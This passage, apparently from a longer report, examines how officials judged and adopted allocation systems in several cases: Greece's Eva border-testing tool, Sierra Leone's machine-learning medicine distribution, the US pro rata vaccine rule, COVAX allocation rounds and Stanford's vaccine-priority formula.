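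Some of these results probably apply to officials who divide supplies. There is no obvious reason for their stated trust to predict their behaviour better than other people's does, or for them to be less attached to their own judgement than police officers are. The clinical results are harder to apply. A patient has a correct diagnosis, whereas the right share for South depends partly on how much a minimum share matters. Officials may also have days to decide and several colleagues to help, and they will have to defend the result to the regions that lose. A ministry can learn something from the public's reactions about how residents may receive an explanation, but little about whether the signing official will use it well.

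Evaluations with public health staff do not always isolate the effect of explanations. In *Protocol-aware epidemic forecasting across heterogeneous public health surveillance systems*, 12 practitioners each reviewed 30 past situations with forecasts from three systems. Only one system came with a written rationale, so any preference for it could be due to either the forecasts or the rationale.

A better experiment would recruit people who prepare or sign regional allocations and give each a series of cases like the three-region example. They would know the objective and write down their own plan before seeing the model's. Some recommendations would be sound, and others would contain a planted error, such as a clerk having swapped the estimates for East and South. The researchers would randomly assign each recommendation no explanation, a faithful one, or an empty one of the same length as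 the faithful one. Comparing the faithful and empty versions would show whether officials respond to an explanation's content or only to being given one. To test for selective adherence, the researchers would also change the regions' names so that the same figures sometimes belonged to a region with a poor reputation.

Studies of how explanations affect officials' judgement should ask some participants to reconsider their plans without seeing any recommendation. Otherwise, researchers might credit an explanation with changes of mind that would have happened anyway. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should receive a kidney, and four changed their opinions during the conversation.

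The experiment could also count the lives lost through each mistake. If East's and South's estimates are swapped, the maximising rule gives East nothing and South 90,000 doses, and averts 420 deaths instead of 510. An official who distrusts a plan and falls back on pro rata allocation averts 450, so rejecting the faulty plan saves 30 lives and rejecting the sound one loses 60. Rejecting every recommendation would save more lives than accepting them all only if more than two thirds were faulty, so an explanation that only made officials more suspicious would usually do harm. An official who gives South a minimum allocation because no region should be left with nothing has not made this kind of mistake, so the researchers should record such changes separately.

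The study would have to be large. Suppose it compares officials who see faithful explanations with officials who see none, and each group judges equal numbers of sound and faulty recommendations. If each group makes n decisions of each kind, the standard error of the difference in warranted trust is at most about 1/√n. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true improvement of 10 percentage points, the researchers need a standard error of about 3.6 points (10/2.8). This takes 784 decisions of each kind in each group, or about 3,100 in all. If every official judged 12 cases and the decisions were independent, the researchers would need about 260 officials for this comparison alone, and more to test the empty explanation. A study with only as many decisions as the police experiment could reliably detect only an improvement of about 33 points or more. Few countries have 260 people who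 divide medical supplies between regions, so several ministries would probably have to run the experiment together.

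## Why officials adopted two deployed systems, in Greece and Sierra Leone

Until several ministries run such an experiment, the closest evidence comes from countries where officials have used a model to divide real supplies. In the summer of 2020, Greece used a system called Eva to decide which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. Since 2023, Sierra Leone has used another system to decide how much free medicine each public clinic receives. Hamsa Bastani, an operations researcher at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, helped build both. Her team made Eva simple enough for policymakers to follow. For Sierra Leone, the team used a forecasting model that is much harder to understand, and officials adopted that system too.

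Most of what is known about either adoption comes from people who took part in it. Five of the researchers who wrote up Eva served on Greece's COVID-19 taskforce, and four of the seven who wrote up the Sierra Leone system worked for the country's government.

### How Eva chose travellers to test

Greece reopened to tourists with enough tests for about 17 per cent of arriving households. At least a day before travelling, one member of each household filled in a form giving their country and region of origin, age group and sex. From August to the end of October 2020, a system called Eva used these forms and recent test results to choose whom to test at 40 airports, seaports and land crossings. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe the method in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*.

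Only about 2 travellers in 1,000 were infected, which made it hard to estimate the rate for countries that sent few people. If 50 travellers from a small country take a test and one is positive, the observed rate is 2 per cent, but the next 500 might all be negative. In the two weeks before 1 September, relying on each country's observed rate was less accurate than assuming that nobody was infected. Eva therefore combined the observed rate with an average:

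estimate = (S × average rate + n × observed rate) ÷ (S + n)

Here n is the number of recent tests on travellers from the country, and the average rate is for all countries under the same travel rules. S determines how much the average counts, and the program calculates S from past results. Suppose S is 300 and the average rate is 0.2 per cent. The small country with one positive in 50 tests then gets an estimate of about 0.5 per cent. A country with 100 positives in 5,000 tests has the same observed rate of 2 per cent, but its estimate is 1.9 per cent because it has many more tests.

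The program usually treated everyone from a country as one group. Once a week, it used a statistical method called LASSO to find places whose travellers were infected clearly more often than others from the same country. If Madrid stood out, for example, the program split Spain into two groups, Madrid and everywhere else. The forms allowed for more than 500,000 combinations of region, age and sex, but over the summer the method separated only a handful of regions. It never separated a group by age or sex, perhaps because one person's details represented a whole household.

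Testing only people from the countries with the highest estimates would have left Greece with no recent results from anywhere else, and an outbreak in a country that had seemed safe could have gone unnoticed. Computer scientists call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after a gambler who must decide whether to keep playing the slot machine that has paid best or try the others. Eva gave each group a score that rose with its estimated infection rate and with the uncertainty of that estimate. Each night the program followed these steps:

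1. Find the group with the highest score that still has untested travellers.
2. Assign a test to one of them, at a point of entry with tests to spare.
3. Reduce the uncertainty in that group's estimate, as if the expected result had already arrived, and recalculate its score.
4. Repeat until the tests or the travellers run out.

Laboratories took up to two days to return results. Without the third step, a group with an uncertain estimate would have kept its high score in the meantime and received far more tests than the program needed to learn about it. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues calculated the effect for 1 September in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*. Without the third step, the program would have tested over half the travellers from a country with an estimated 0.54 infections per 1,000, but only about 30 per cent of those from a country with 2.89.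 The program instead tested nearly everyone from the second country and very few from the first.

### What Greek officials could follow

Bastani and colleagues say that they made many of their choices to win the trust of policymakers who mostly had no technical training:

- They kept the number of groups small and defined them by place, so that health officials could compare the estimates with other sources.
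- They used a weighted average, which made it easy to explain why a country with few tests had an estimate close to the average.
- They gave officials a dashboard showing the uncertainty in every estimate, and another comparing tests with arrivals. Some colleagues had thought it wasteful to test travellers from apparently safe countries, and the charts showed them how little anyone knew about some of those countries.
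- They gave each group a single score, which always came out the same from the same data. A popular alternative, Thompson sampling, relies on random draws, which would have made the allocations harder to explain.
- They let policymakers choose between complete plans for linking points of entry to laboratories, because the policymakers were reluctant or unable to say how much money finding one more infection was worth. The plans ranged from 31 routes to 43, and the extra routes found only slightly more infections.

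The last choice made the decision easier but left the trade-off unstated. Anyone who picks a plan with fewer routes saves on transport but accepts that some infections will go unnoticed.

The researchers also wanted one more positive result never to lower any group's estimate. They checked whether a gradient boosted machine, an opaque model of the same family as XGBoost, met this requirement, using 67,154 records. Adding one invented infected traveller from one country raised a second country's estimate by 504 per cent and cut a third's by 81 per cent. The third country's estimate had been above 3 per cent, high enough for officials to discuss new travel rules. An official who saw it fall to about 0.6 per cent overnight because of one traveller from elsewhere would have had good reason to distrust the system.

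Eva's own method is guaranteed to pass this test only as the number of groups grows without limit. With a finite number of groups, an extra case can also change S, which may slightly lower the estimate for a country with few infections. The comparison concerned stability, so it doesn't show how many infections Greece would have missed or caught with the opaque model.

Officials did not review each day's choice of travellers. Eva started at midnight and had to send every traveller a code within five minutes. Officials used its estimates mainly for other decisions, such as where to send mobile testing teams and whether to "grey-list" a country, requiring its travellers to show a negative test before arrival. Grey-listing cut non-essential travel from a country by about 39 per cent. Eva suggested countries to grey-list, but officials made the decision because they wanted to consider other factors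 and did not want to commit to a fixed threshold. They grey-listed ten countries that summer. The researchers who had built Eva met the government's COVID-19 committee twice a week, so officials could regularly question them about it.

### How many more infections Eva found

In August and September, Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have found with the same number of tests. Against three rules that tested travellers according to published figures for their country, the estimated ratio ranged from 1.25 for the rule based on the share of tests that were positive to 1.45 for the rule based on cases per head.

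These figures come from reweighting Eva's own results, since Greece did not run the other methods alongside it. Suppose Eva tested 80 per cent of travellers from one country and found 40 infections. Random testing would have covered about 17 per cent of those travellers, so it would have found about 8.5 infections. If Eva tested 5 per cent of travellers from another country and found one infection, random testing would have found about 3.4. Adding up such estimates gives the total for random testing. The method works only if Eva tested some travellers from every group, so the tests that had seemed wasteful also made this evaluation possible.

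Random testing was the government's original plan, but Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta call it a weak benchmark in a later chapter, *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*. Eva's advantage shrank as tests became less scarce. In October, when Greece could test about 31 per cent of arrivals instead of 18 per cent, Eva found 1.36 times as many infections as random testing and only 1.09 to 1.14 times as many as the rules based on published figures.

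Bastani and colleagues also tested whether published data could identify countries where more than 0.5 per cent of travellers were infected. Models using cases, deaths and testing rates did hardly better than guessing. Tourists may differ from the people a country tests at home, and changes in published cases typically appeared about nine days after changes among travellers. If a government had complained that grey-listing was unfair because its case numbers were low, Greece could have pointed to recent tests on travellers from that country.

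But Eva's allocations did not have to satisfy regions that wanted more tests. Few travellers want to be picked for a test and then isolate until the result arrives. A country whose citizens received few tests lost nothing, whereas South loses doses that could have saved lives there. Greek officials' acceptance of Eva is therefore weak evidence that a losing region would accept a similar explanation.

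### How Sierra Leone matches medicines to clinics

Sierra Leone's clinics compete for supplies. Since 2010 the government has promised free care to pregnant women and children under five, but according to Analytics at Wharton's *Using Machine Learning to Distribute Aid in Sierra Leone with Angel Chung*, donors provide 70 to 80 per cent of the medicines, in amounts that vary widely. The programme is still running. In November 2026 the government began another nationwide distribution, as Kamuskay (2026) reported in *Sierra Leone Begins Nationwide Distribution of Free Healthcare Medicines*.

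The National Medical Supplies Agency used to divide each quarter's stock among 16 districts with a complicated spreadsheet, and the districts then supplied their own clinics. District managers made large changes to the results by hand because they thought the amounts did not match what clinics needed. Some clinics ran out while others had more than they could use.

The new system, which Chung, Bayoh and colleagues describe in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines in Sierra Leone via Machine Learning*, sets a quantity for each clinic directly. It first forecasts demand with a random forest, which is closely related to the hard-to-follow model in the kidney simulations. Each product had an average of only 28 reliable records per clinic, so the forest is trained on data from all clinics and related products together.

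Poor clinics often have the worst records because they lack staff to keep them. To stop this from distorting the forecasts, the researchers estimated how many people each clinic serves from census data, satellite images and travel times. They used these estimates to create artificial records and trained the forest on a mixture of real and artificial ones. The artificial records serve much the same purpose as the average rate in Eva's formula, but their effect on one clinic's forecast is hard to trace because it is spread across hundreds of branches. In Greece, an official could see exactly how much the average counted for a given country.

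The researchers then trained the forest again, giving more weight to clinics likely to run short, where a forecasting error does the most harm. Finally, an optimiser divides each product to minimise expected unmet demand, the total over all clinics of

max(demand − delivery − stock already held, 0)

Policymakers proposed this objective, which the researchers describe as the number of patients turned away. The optimiser is easier to explain than the forecast. Its best plan gives every clinic that receives a product the same predicted chance of running out. If one clinic had a higher chance than another, moving a packet from the second to the first would serve more patients on average.

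In Sierra Leone, this rule also usually spreads the supply among clinics, because each extra packet sent to a clinic is less likely to be needed than the one before. Maximising deaths averted had no such effect in the three-region example, because every dose sent to East did the same amount of good.

The rule can still work against some clinics. Suppose two clinics hold no stock and are each expected to need 100 packets, but the standard deviation of demand is 10 packets at the first and 30 at the second. If there are 230 packets, the first should get 107.5 and the second 122.5, since the second needs a larger reserve. If there are only 170, the first gets 92.5 and the second 77.5. In a shortage, the clinic with less predictable demand therefore gets less, even though both have the same chance of running out. The artificial records don't directly correct this, because the system uses each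 clinic's own history to estimate how much its demand varies. A manager who knows that a clinic's figures look erratic because its only clerk was ill would have a good reason to change the quantity.

### A readable rule on the same data

Before introducing the system, Chung and colleagues tested it on past data, assuming low supplies. They report the percentage by which it reduced unmet demand compared with several other methods. Readers can use these percentages to calculate how many units of demand each of those methods would have left unmet for every 100 left unmet by the new system.

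| Method | Unmet demand |
|---|---|
| New system | 100 |
| New system without extra weight on likely shortages | 105 |
| Shares based on the number of women and children | 137 |
| Three-month average demand, then the optimiser | 833 |
| Existing spreadsheet | about 5,000 |

The third method divides stock among small administrative areas, called chiefdoms, by their number of women and children, then treats all clinics within a chiefdom equally. Anyone with a census could check it. The spreadsheet left more demand unmet than the new system, and this method would have removed about 99 per cent of that excess. It would still have left 37 per cent more demand unmet than the new system, so many patients could have gone without medicine.

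The spreadsheet probably did better in practice than in this test because managers corrected its results. The field trial compared the new system with that existing practice, so it doesn't show how much Sierra Leone gained by using a random forest instead of a population rule. Officials who had to justify the more complex model to a clinic that received less under it would find the 37 per cent figure more useful than the comparison with a bad spreadsheet.

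### The trial in five districts

In May 2023 the government introduced the system in five districts, Tonkolili, Falaba, Karene, Kono and Pujehun, which it had selected by a randomised schedule. It had already decided how much the other 11 districts would receive. The evaluation covered 1,058 facilities, 312 of them in the five districts. Clinics record what they give out but not whom they turn away, so Chung and colleagues measured consumption. If demand stays the same, higher consumption means fewer patients leave without medicine.

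They used synthetic difference-in-differences, which gives more weight to facilities elsewhere whose earlier consumption followed a similar path to that of the five districts. It then compares how consumption changed in the two groups once the new system was in use. Consumption rose by 19 per cent more than it would have done without the system. The preprint also reports a rise of 44 per cent at facilities that had previously run out of something.

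A version of the study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, and accounts of it give some figures that differ from the preprint's. *Data from: Improving access to essential medicines via decision-aware machine learning* (2026), which includes an abstract, also gives the 19 per cent rise but estimates that the national system covers 2 million women and children, where the preprint says 3.7 million. *Transforming health care logistics with low cost AI*, Knowledge at Wharton's account of the *Nature* paper, also gives 2 million, and reports a rise of 32 per cent at poorer, more remote facilities with chronic shortages. The two groups of underserved facilities may not be the same, but 2 million and 32 per cent are safer to quote because they accompany the later version.

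The random choice of districts makes this stronger evidence than Eva's reweighted results. But five districts is a small number, and the analysis appears to treat each facility as independent. Clinics in one district share managers, roads and outbreaks, so the 19 per cent figure is probably less certain than the reported significance level of 1 per cent suggests. Facilities ran out of products less often, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial tested how well the system divided a set supply among facilities in five districts, not whether it would divide the national supply fairly among all 16.

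The preprint also compares the system's products with 25 others that officials continued to allocate by existing methods. This comparison includes the period after the system went nationwide and gives a larger increase, which the preprint reports as 48 per cent in the main text but 40 per cent in the supplement.

### How the new system fitted into existing work

Officials in Sierra Leone got a system that worked much like the one they knew, although its forecast was not readable. They upload a spreadsheet of available stock to a web application, run the program and download the quantities for each clinic, in the same format as before. The application costs $30 a month to run and needs no extra staff, and the government now owns it.

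The researchers held two training sessions for policymakers and frontline workers on how the system worked and what its results meant. During the trial, the agency's management and the district pharmaceutical managers reviewed the quantities before they were final, and district managers could override them.

Chung also spent weeks training people individually in Freetown, the capital. She told Knowledge at Wharton that local officials had feared an AI tool from abroad "might replace their jobs or leave them responsible if something went wrong". The team presented it as a tool to support their decisions and left them the final say. This addresses the fear of losing jobs better than the fear of being held responsible, because an official who can override a recommended quantity may well be blamed for approving a bad one, even if the screen didn't show how the system calculated it.

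Local knowledge also changed the researchers' minds. *Behind the Paper*, a first-person account by a member of the team, says the team had wondered whether to give priority to small rural clinics or to preventing shortages at larger facilities. On visits, they found that small clinics were often unreliable or closed, so patients in urgent need travelled to larger ones. A model trained on clinic records could easily have missed this, and an explanation of its forecasts would not have revealed it. Officials and health workers could influence the priorities before the program produced any quantities.

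The researchers compared deliveries with the system's recommendations and found that compliance ranged from 89 per cent in Pujehun to 100 per cent in Tonkolili. They attributed the lower figures to problems with logistics and communication. Every district reported full compliance from the next quarter on.

They also estimate that consumption rose by 36 per cent in the three districts with compliance above 95 per cent. That figure is probably too high, because the calculation credits those three districts with any benefit in Kono and Pujehun. It treats Kono and Pujehun as if they had not used the system, although about nine tenths of what they did matched its recommendations.

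### Acceptance without readability

Bastani and colleagues credit transparency with building trust across the Greek government. They are well placed to judge because they saw officials react to the charts. But no group of officials received the same recommendations from an opaque system, so nobody knows whether they would have rejected one. The Greek officials may also have adopted the system because they knew scientists on the project, had frequent meetings and urgently needed to reopen the border. Sierra Leone shows that officials will adopt a system with a complex forecast, at least when they already distrust the method it replaces.

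The two governments also needed different things from their models. Greek epidemiologists followed the infection estimates daily, and several ministries based other decisions on them, so officials would want to know why if an estimate changed for no apparent reason. Sierra Leone's agency needed quantities for about 45 products at over a thousand facilities, or more than 45,000 figures each quarter. Nobody could read an explanation of every figure, however simple the model. A manager could still need one for a clinic whose delivery had halved, but Chung and colleagues describe no display that would provide it.

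Managers may have followed every recommendation because the quantities were good enough to need no correction, because they had stopped checking, or because they could no longer tell when a quantity was wrong. If managers follow every recommendation, including faulty ones, their warranted trust is zero, even if consumption has risen. When they used the old spreadsheet, managers made many changes, and some of those presumably corrected real mistakes.

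The government's records could help to settle this, because they include what the system recommended and how much each clinic received, used and had left. Researchers could check whether clinics in Pujehun and Kono whose deliveries differed from the recommendation had fewer shortages and less waste than similar clinics whose deliveries matched it. They would need to know why each quantity had changed, since a delivery may differ because a lorry failed to arrive rather than because a manager decided to change it. Later quarters can't provide this comparison, because full compliance left no changes to study.

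## Whether publishing a simple rule is enough

Sierra Leone's officials adopted a system whose forecasts they could not check by hand. During the COVID-19 pandemic, three other authorities divided scarce vaccine by rules that used no machine learning and were short enough to fit on a page. The US government divided doses among states, COVAX among countries, and Stanford Medicine, a hospital group in California, among its own staff. People still complained that the results were secret, unfair or both, which suggests that a readable rule is not enough to justify an allocation.

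### The US rule and the software that ran it

The federal government calculated each state's doses in Tiberius, an online platform built by the data company Palantir. The official explanation comes from Simunaci, in *Pro rata vaccine distribution is fair, equitable*, an article from the Defense Department's press office. Each week officials estimated how many doses the manufacturers would deliver, allowing for production problems. They held back about 5 per cent as a safety stock and divided the rest by adult population:

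state's doses = 0.95 × expected supply × (adults in the state ÷ adults in all places served)

State population figures came from a 2018 release of a Census Bureau survey. Doses went to the 50 states, eight territories and associated states, six large cities, and five federal bodies such as the Defense Department and the Indian Health Service. Each recipient then decided whom to vaccinate first.

Alex Azar, the health secretary, approved the method on 6 November 2020, before any vaccine had US authorisation. General Gus Perna, the operation's chief operating officer, said officials had considered several approaches and found this one the "most fair and equitable". Simunaci's article doesn't name the other approaches. A state with a severe outbreak could therefore learn how the government had calculated its share, but not why it had decided against counting cases.

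Even this rule required judgement about whom to count. The Defense Department's population of soldiers, relatives and retirees overlapped with those of the states and the veterans' health service, so officials settled on an approximate figure. Tribal populations were harder to account for. The Indian Health Service asked 706 health facilities whether they wanted vaccine from the Service or from their state. Officials saw that people served by facilities that chose the state might lose out, so they added a "sovereign nation supplement", which gave those states an extra pro rata amount based on the facilities that had chosen them.

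Double counting probably caused the imbalance. A state's census total already included its tribal residents, so a facility brought in doses on top of the state's share only if it chose the Service. Nobody could have found this by reading the formula, because it depended on what each facility had chosen.

### Why people called a one-line rule a black box

Before distribution began, the Department of Defense announced in *Tiberius Platform Aids COVID-19 Logistics, Delivery* that shares would be based on adult population. Yet in early 2021 a *New York Times* article, reprinted by San Jose Inside, reported that some health officials and researchers considered the algorithm a black box. Rebecca Weintraub of Harvard Medical School asked why the government couldn't publish its methods and why states weren't getting the number of doses they expected. The presenter of Marketplace's *Algorithms for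 vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) also complained that the public did not know what data the federal government used.

These complaints make more sense if they are about the rule's inputs. Suppose a state has 1.9 per cent of the adults. If officials expect 5 million doses one week, the state gets 95,000. If they expect 4 million the next week, it gets 76,000. The rule hasn't changed, but the state gets 19,000 fewer doses, and its health department can't tell why unless it knows the supply estimate. Publishing that estimate beside every state's allocation would have answered most such questions. A state could have seen whether every allocation had fallen by a fifth, which suggests a shortfall from the manufacturers, or only its own, which suggests a mistake or a cancelled order.

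Some states reported receiving fewer doses than the algorithm had allotted, or having orders cancelled without notice. The federal health department replied that 99.9 per cent of state orders had arrived on schedule. Both accounts could be true if the department counted only the orders it had accepted.

Other complaints were about how the rule affected people's work. States learned their allotments week by week, which made it hard to plan a months-long campaign. They also had to write separate delivery plans for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, even when both were going to the same clinic. Michelle Fiscus, who ran Tennessee's immunisation programme, said her team had first planned deliveries on a paper map covered in sticky notes. These problems had nothing to do with whether the formula was readable, and any state official could have explained them to the federal government in advance.

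Anyone who knew the rule's data source could point out that the census survey may undercount unauthorised immigrants and tribal communities. Demographers still thought the survey was the best source available.

The federal formula also explained only the first of several divisions of the doses. Oregon put teachers ahead of older people, and New Jersey put smokers ahead of teachers. Tennessee sent extra doses to 35 counties that the virus had hit hardest, including Haywood County, where the death rate was more than double the state average. Someone in Haywood who wanted to know why a clinic had vaccine would have learned little from the federal rule and more from Tennessee's.

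### COVAX's rule and its referees

COVAX was led by the World Health Organization (WHO), the vaccine-funding alliance Gavi, and CEPI, which funds vaccine development. In an explainer for participating countries, COVAX (2020) set out two phases for allocating vaccines. In the first, each country would receive doses in proportion to its total population until every country had enough for 20 per cent of its people, or for the smaller share it had requested. The stated reason was that the virus threatened everyone.

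In the second phase, if supply was still very short, COVAX would deliver doses faster to countries at higher risk. A risk score would combine threat, such as how quickly the virus was spreading, with vulnerability, such as how full hospitals were. COVAX had not yet chosen the weights. It expected the score to change delivery dates by weeks, not months, and promised that every country would eventually receive its full amount if supply and money were available.

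The process also had two stages. Staff from WHO and Gavi formed a Joint Allocation Taskforce, which proposed how many doses each country should get. An Independent Allocation of Vaccines Group then checked that the proposal was technically sound and free from conflicts of interest. WHO published a further explainer, *Allocation logic and algorithm to support allocation of vaccines* (2021), on 15 February 2021, a week before the group met to consider the first main round.

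That round divided 237 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine among 142 participants, enough for about 5.5 per cent of the population in the average country. According to the reports collected in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *COVAX* (2021), all 12 members of the independent group attended both meetings, reached consensus and recorded no divergent views. COVAX published each participant's doses, and WHO published the members' names. This was a better start on meeting the publicity condition in accountability for reasonableness than most national authorities made.

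Later rounds were harder to follow. In July 2021, COVAX allocated 17 million AstraZeneca doses to 43 lower-income countries for second injections. In *COVAX allocates 17M AstraZeneca vaccine doses, but details are hazy*, Ravelo (2021) noted that some countries were getting less than in their first shipment. Zambia had received 228,000 doses in April but was due only 120,000 in July's allocation. A Gavi spokesperson explained by email that COVAX had taken into account donated doses, including 108,000 that France had given Zambia.

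The explanation is exactly right, since 228,000 minus 108,000 is 120,000 doses. The public got it because a journalist asked, although it would have fit on one line of a table.

Countries that received nothing were given less explanation. Gavi's (2021) report on the sixth round, which shared out 85 million doses of two Chinese vaccines among 60 participants, gave a single list of possible reasons for every absent country. A country might have skipped the round, declined those vaccines, had an allocation awaiting clarification, or already reached higher coverage than others. A government would know whether it had declined the vaccines, but its citizens could not tell from the list whether to blame their own government or COVAX.

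By then, a country's doses depended on much more than its population. For the Pfizer vaccine, Gavi also considered whether a country could store doses at very low temperatures. A lower-income country that COVAX judged unready got nothing in that round, and Gavi warned that this could change other countries' amounts. Each adjustment had a sensible reason, but together they meant a health minister could no longer work out the country's share from the published rule.

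In *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study*, an evaluation commissioned by Gavi's board, Cooper, Jain and colleagues (2023) found that no two rounds in 2021 ran the same way. They describe the changes as a pragmatic response to difficult conditions, but report that the approach was "overly complex and difficult to understand".

### Following the rule while coverage diverged

The part of the rule that stayed simple caused the more serious problem. It divided doses by population and ignored vaccine that countries had bought for themselves. Suppose North had already bought 50,000 doses before the ministry divided its 150,000 by population. North would end up with 100,000 doses for 60,000 older residents and South with 50,000 for 140,000, yet an auditor would find that the ministry had followed its rule exactly.

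In a 2021 board paper, Gavi reported that high-income countries had given 120 doses for every 100 people, while low-income countries had given 3. For October's supply, COVAX counted vaccine from all sources and sent doses only to countries with low coverage. Malay Mail (2021), carrying a Reuters report, said this was the first such round and that under the old method, richer countries with their own contracts were eligible alongside countries with no vaccine. In WHO's *What Needs to Change to Enhance Covid-19 Vaccine Access*, the independent group supported the change and wanted it to continue.

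Gavi's *Annex B* (2021) explains why the first rule failed. The rule's designers wrote it before countries had begun vaccinating, when they had little idea which governments would secure separate deals or how many doses others would donate. They also treated all vaccines as equal and supply plans as more or less fixed. Equal coverage from COVAX is a fair aim if every country depends on COVAX, but once some countries had other suppliers, the same formula no longer led to equal coverage overall.

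Cooper and colleagues say that the designers knew rich countries would buy vaccine elsewhere, but did not expect them to buy so much. Nobody had real data to test the rule on in 2020, but a simulation in which the richest participants bought enough vaccine for their whole populations would have shown the problem. By the spring of 2021 the actual figures were available. COVAX changed the rule about seven months after the first round. Voit and colleagues' criticism that it reacted late therefore seems fair, even though a rule that so many governments had signed up to was difficult to change.

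Countries with no other supplier had the most reason to ask what would happen if the others bought vaccines elsewhere. WHO consulted its member states on the allocation framework, but Cooper and colleagues found that donors and industry from the Global North drove the early design of COVAX as a whole, without meaningful involvement of the countries it was meant to help. Gavi's staff chose this approach to save time, and involvement improved later. Even with earlier involvement, poorer countries might not have won a different rule, because COVAX wanted rich countries to join and pay, and governments that pay into a scheme usually expect a share.

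A rule that counted other supplies from the start would have moved some doses sooner to people who had none, but most of COVAX's shortfall had nothing to do with how it divided the doses it had. COVAX delivered just under 1 billion doses in 2021 against a target of 2 billion, partly because India stopped exporting vaccine during its own second wave. About 87 per cent of the doses delivered that year went to the lower-income countries that the scheme's donor fund supported.

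The second phase also differed from what the 2020 explainer had described. By 2022 vaccine was plentiful, and allocation followed countries' demand instead of a risk score. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) found that unreliable data, unpredictable demand and countries' limited ability to forecast it undermined this approach too. In August 2022 COVAX switched to allocating doses on a rolling basis.

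### Seven residents among the first 5,000

On 16 December 2020, Stanford Health Care's *COVID-19 Vaccine Media Kit* (2020) announced that experts in ethics, infection control and operations had drawn up principles for vaccinating staff, including equity and transparency. The first doses would go mainly to people caring for patients in "higher acuity settings", such as intensive care. The next day, Stanford's roughly 1,300 residents and fellows, who are doctors in training, learned that only seven of them were among the first 5,000 recipients. A random draw from the roughly 35,000 workers Stanford planned to vaccinate would have included about 186 residents and fellows.

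A formula had given each employee a score between 0 and 3.48. According to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020), the inputs included age, job type, and three measures of COVID-19 by job or department: how common it was, what proportion of tests were positive, and what share of Stanford's tests the job accounted for. Residents did badly on both age and workplace:

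- **Age:** The formula favoured staff over 65 and under 25. Most residents are probably in between, since they have finished medical school but are early in their careers.
- **Workplace:** Residents rotate between units, so they had no assigned "location" to enter. An email quoted in Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020) said that they therefore received zero points for it.

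Senior doctors could score well on both without seeing patients in person. Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, describe a 68-year-old clinician who normally works with hospital patients but now sees them by video. The formula would still have counted the risk of the normal job.

Ross and Brodwin suggest that the formula was designed to prevent deaths more than infections, which would explain the weight on age. Niraj Sehgal, Stanford's chief medical officer, made a similar point in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020). This is a real choice between values, since giving more weight to severe illness moves younger staff down the list and giving more weight to direct care moves others down. But it doesn't excuse the result, because Stanford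 had already announced that it was putting direct care first.

Mary Leonard, a department chair, explained that most residents and fellows were within the first 10,000 places on the list, but only 5,000 doses were available in the first wave. Leaders "did not recognize that essentially none" of the residents would be included. They could read every term in the formula, but they lacked a count of who was in the first 5,000 places, which someone with the list could have made in minutes.

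The developers may have been careless because the formula was easy to read. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that they may have assumed it would work because they understood all its factors. He suggested they could have emailed the tool to staff, asked them to enter their age, job and level of training, and looked at the result.

### Who knew, and what they blamed

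The chief residents wrote to Stanford's leaders on Thursday 17 December and said they understood that someone had identified the error on Tuesday and that leaders had decided not to revise the plan (quoted in Wamsley, *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents*). Sehgal declined to tell the student newspaper whether leaders had known about an error in the algorithm. He said the mistake was that lists intended for review had gone out and people had taken them as final. If the residents were right, a more readable formula would have made no difference, because people had already found the fault and chosen not to fix it.

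On Friday at least 100 residents and fellows protested at the hospital. Tim Morrison, a manager, told them, "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work." His explanation was inaccurate, because people had chosen the inputs and weights and the program had applied them as written. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies bias in health algorithms, said in Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* that people who design an algorithm should not hide behind "an error in the algorithm." Blaming the algorithm also kept the residents from learning who had decided how much age should count.

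The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, lists the case even though the system did not use machine learning. It classifies the failure as one of specification, meaning that the system did not do what its designers really intended.

Other hospitals' experience suggests that scoring people was not itself the mistake. The University of California's hospital in San Francisco used no formula. Its committee put everyone who worked in COVID-19 units and emergency rooms, including cleaners, in the same priority group, and just over half of the first 896 people vaccinated were nurses and residents. But Providence, a hospital system with more than 200,000 employees and contractors, used a scoring algorithm, and the *New York Times* article describes its rollout as smoother than Stanford's. Providence had asked its workers what they did and where, while Stanford seems to have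 relied on records that had no location for residents.

Stanford quickly corrected the problem. It asked department heads to name the staff at highest risk, and by Monday night it had vaccinated more than 600 residents and fellows. A new method ranked workplaces in three levels of exposure, and chief residents took part in the discussions that produced it.

### From hospital staff to regions

The Los Angeles Times' *Stanford ‘neglecting its front-line workers’ in COVID-19 vaccine rollout, doctors say* (2020) quotes Christine Santiago, a Stanford resident, who feared that the episode was "a harbinger of population-level inequities". The comparison between a hospital and a region has limits. Stanford's formula decided who came first, so a low score meant no dose that week, whereas under many regional rules it means a smaller delivery. The residents could also see which colleagues had received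 invitations, and they worked in the same building as the people who could change the list. People in South would find it much harder to learn what North had received.

Regional data could have a gap much like the missing location. In the point score for the three regions, North earned a point because its hospital admissions had doubled in a fortnight. If North's hospitals were too busy to report and the software treated the blank as a "no", North's score would fall from 4 to 3 and its share from about 43,900 doses to 35,500. The rule would still be readable, but a region's director would spot the mistake only by seeing the data entered for the region, with any blanks marked.

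The maximising rule has an equivalent of the 5,000-dose cut-off. Suppose officials expected 200,000 doses and approved the rule after seeing that South would get 40,000. If only 150,000 arrived, South would get none. A ministry can guard against this by running its rule at several levels of supply before anyone approves it.

Any such system can easily miss people who belong to no single unit. Stanford's residents moved between departments, and some tribal patients were not clearly covered by either the Indian Health Service or a state. COVAX reserved 5 per cent of its doses for refugees and others whom national programmes might not reach. A ministry that divides doses by registered population needs a similar provision for seasonal workers and displaced people.

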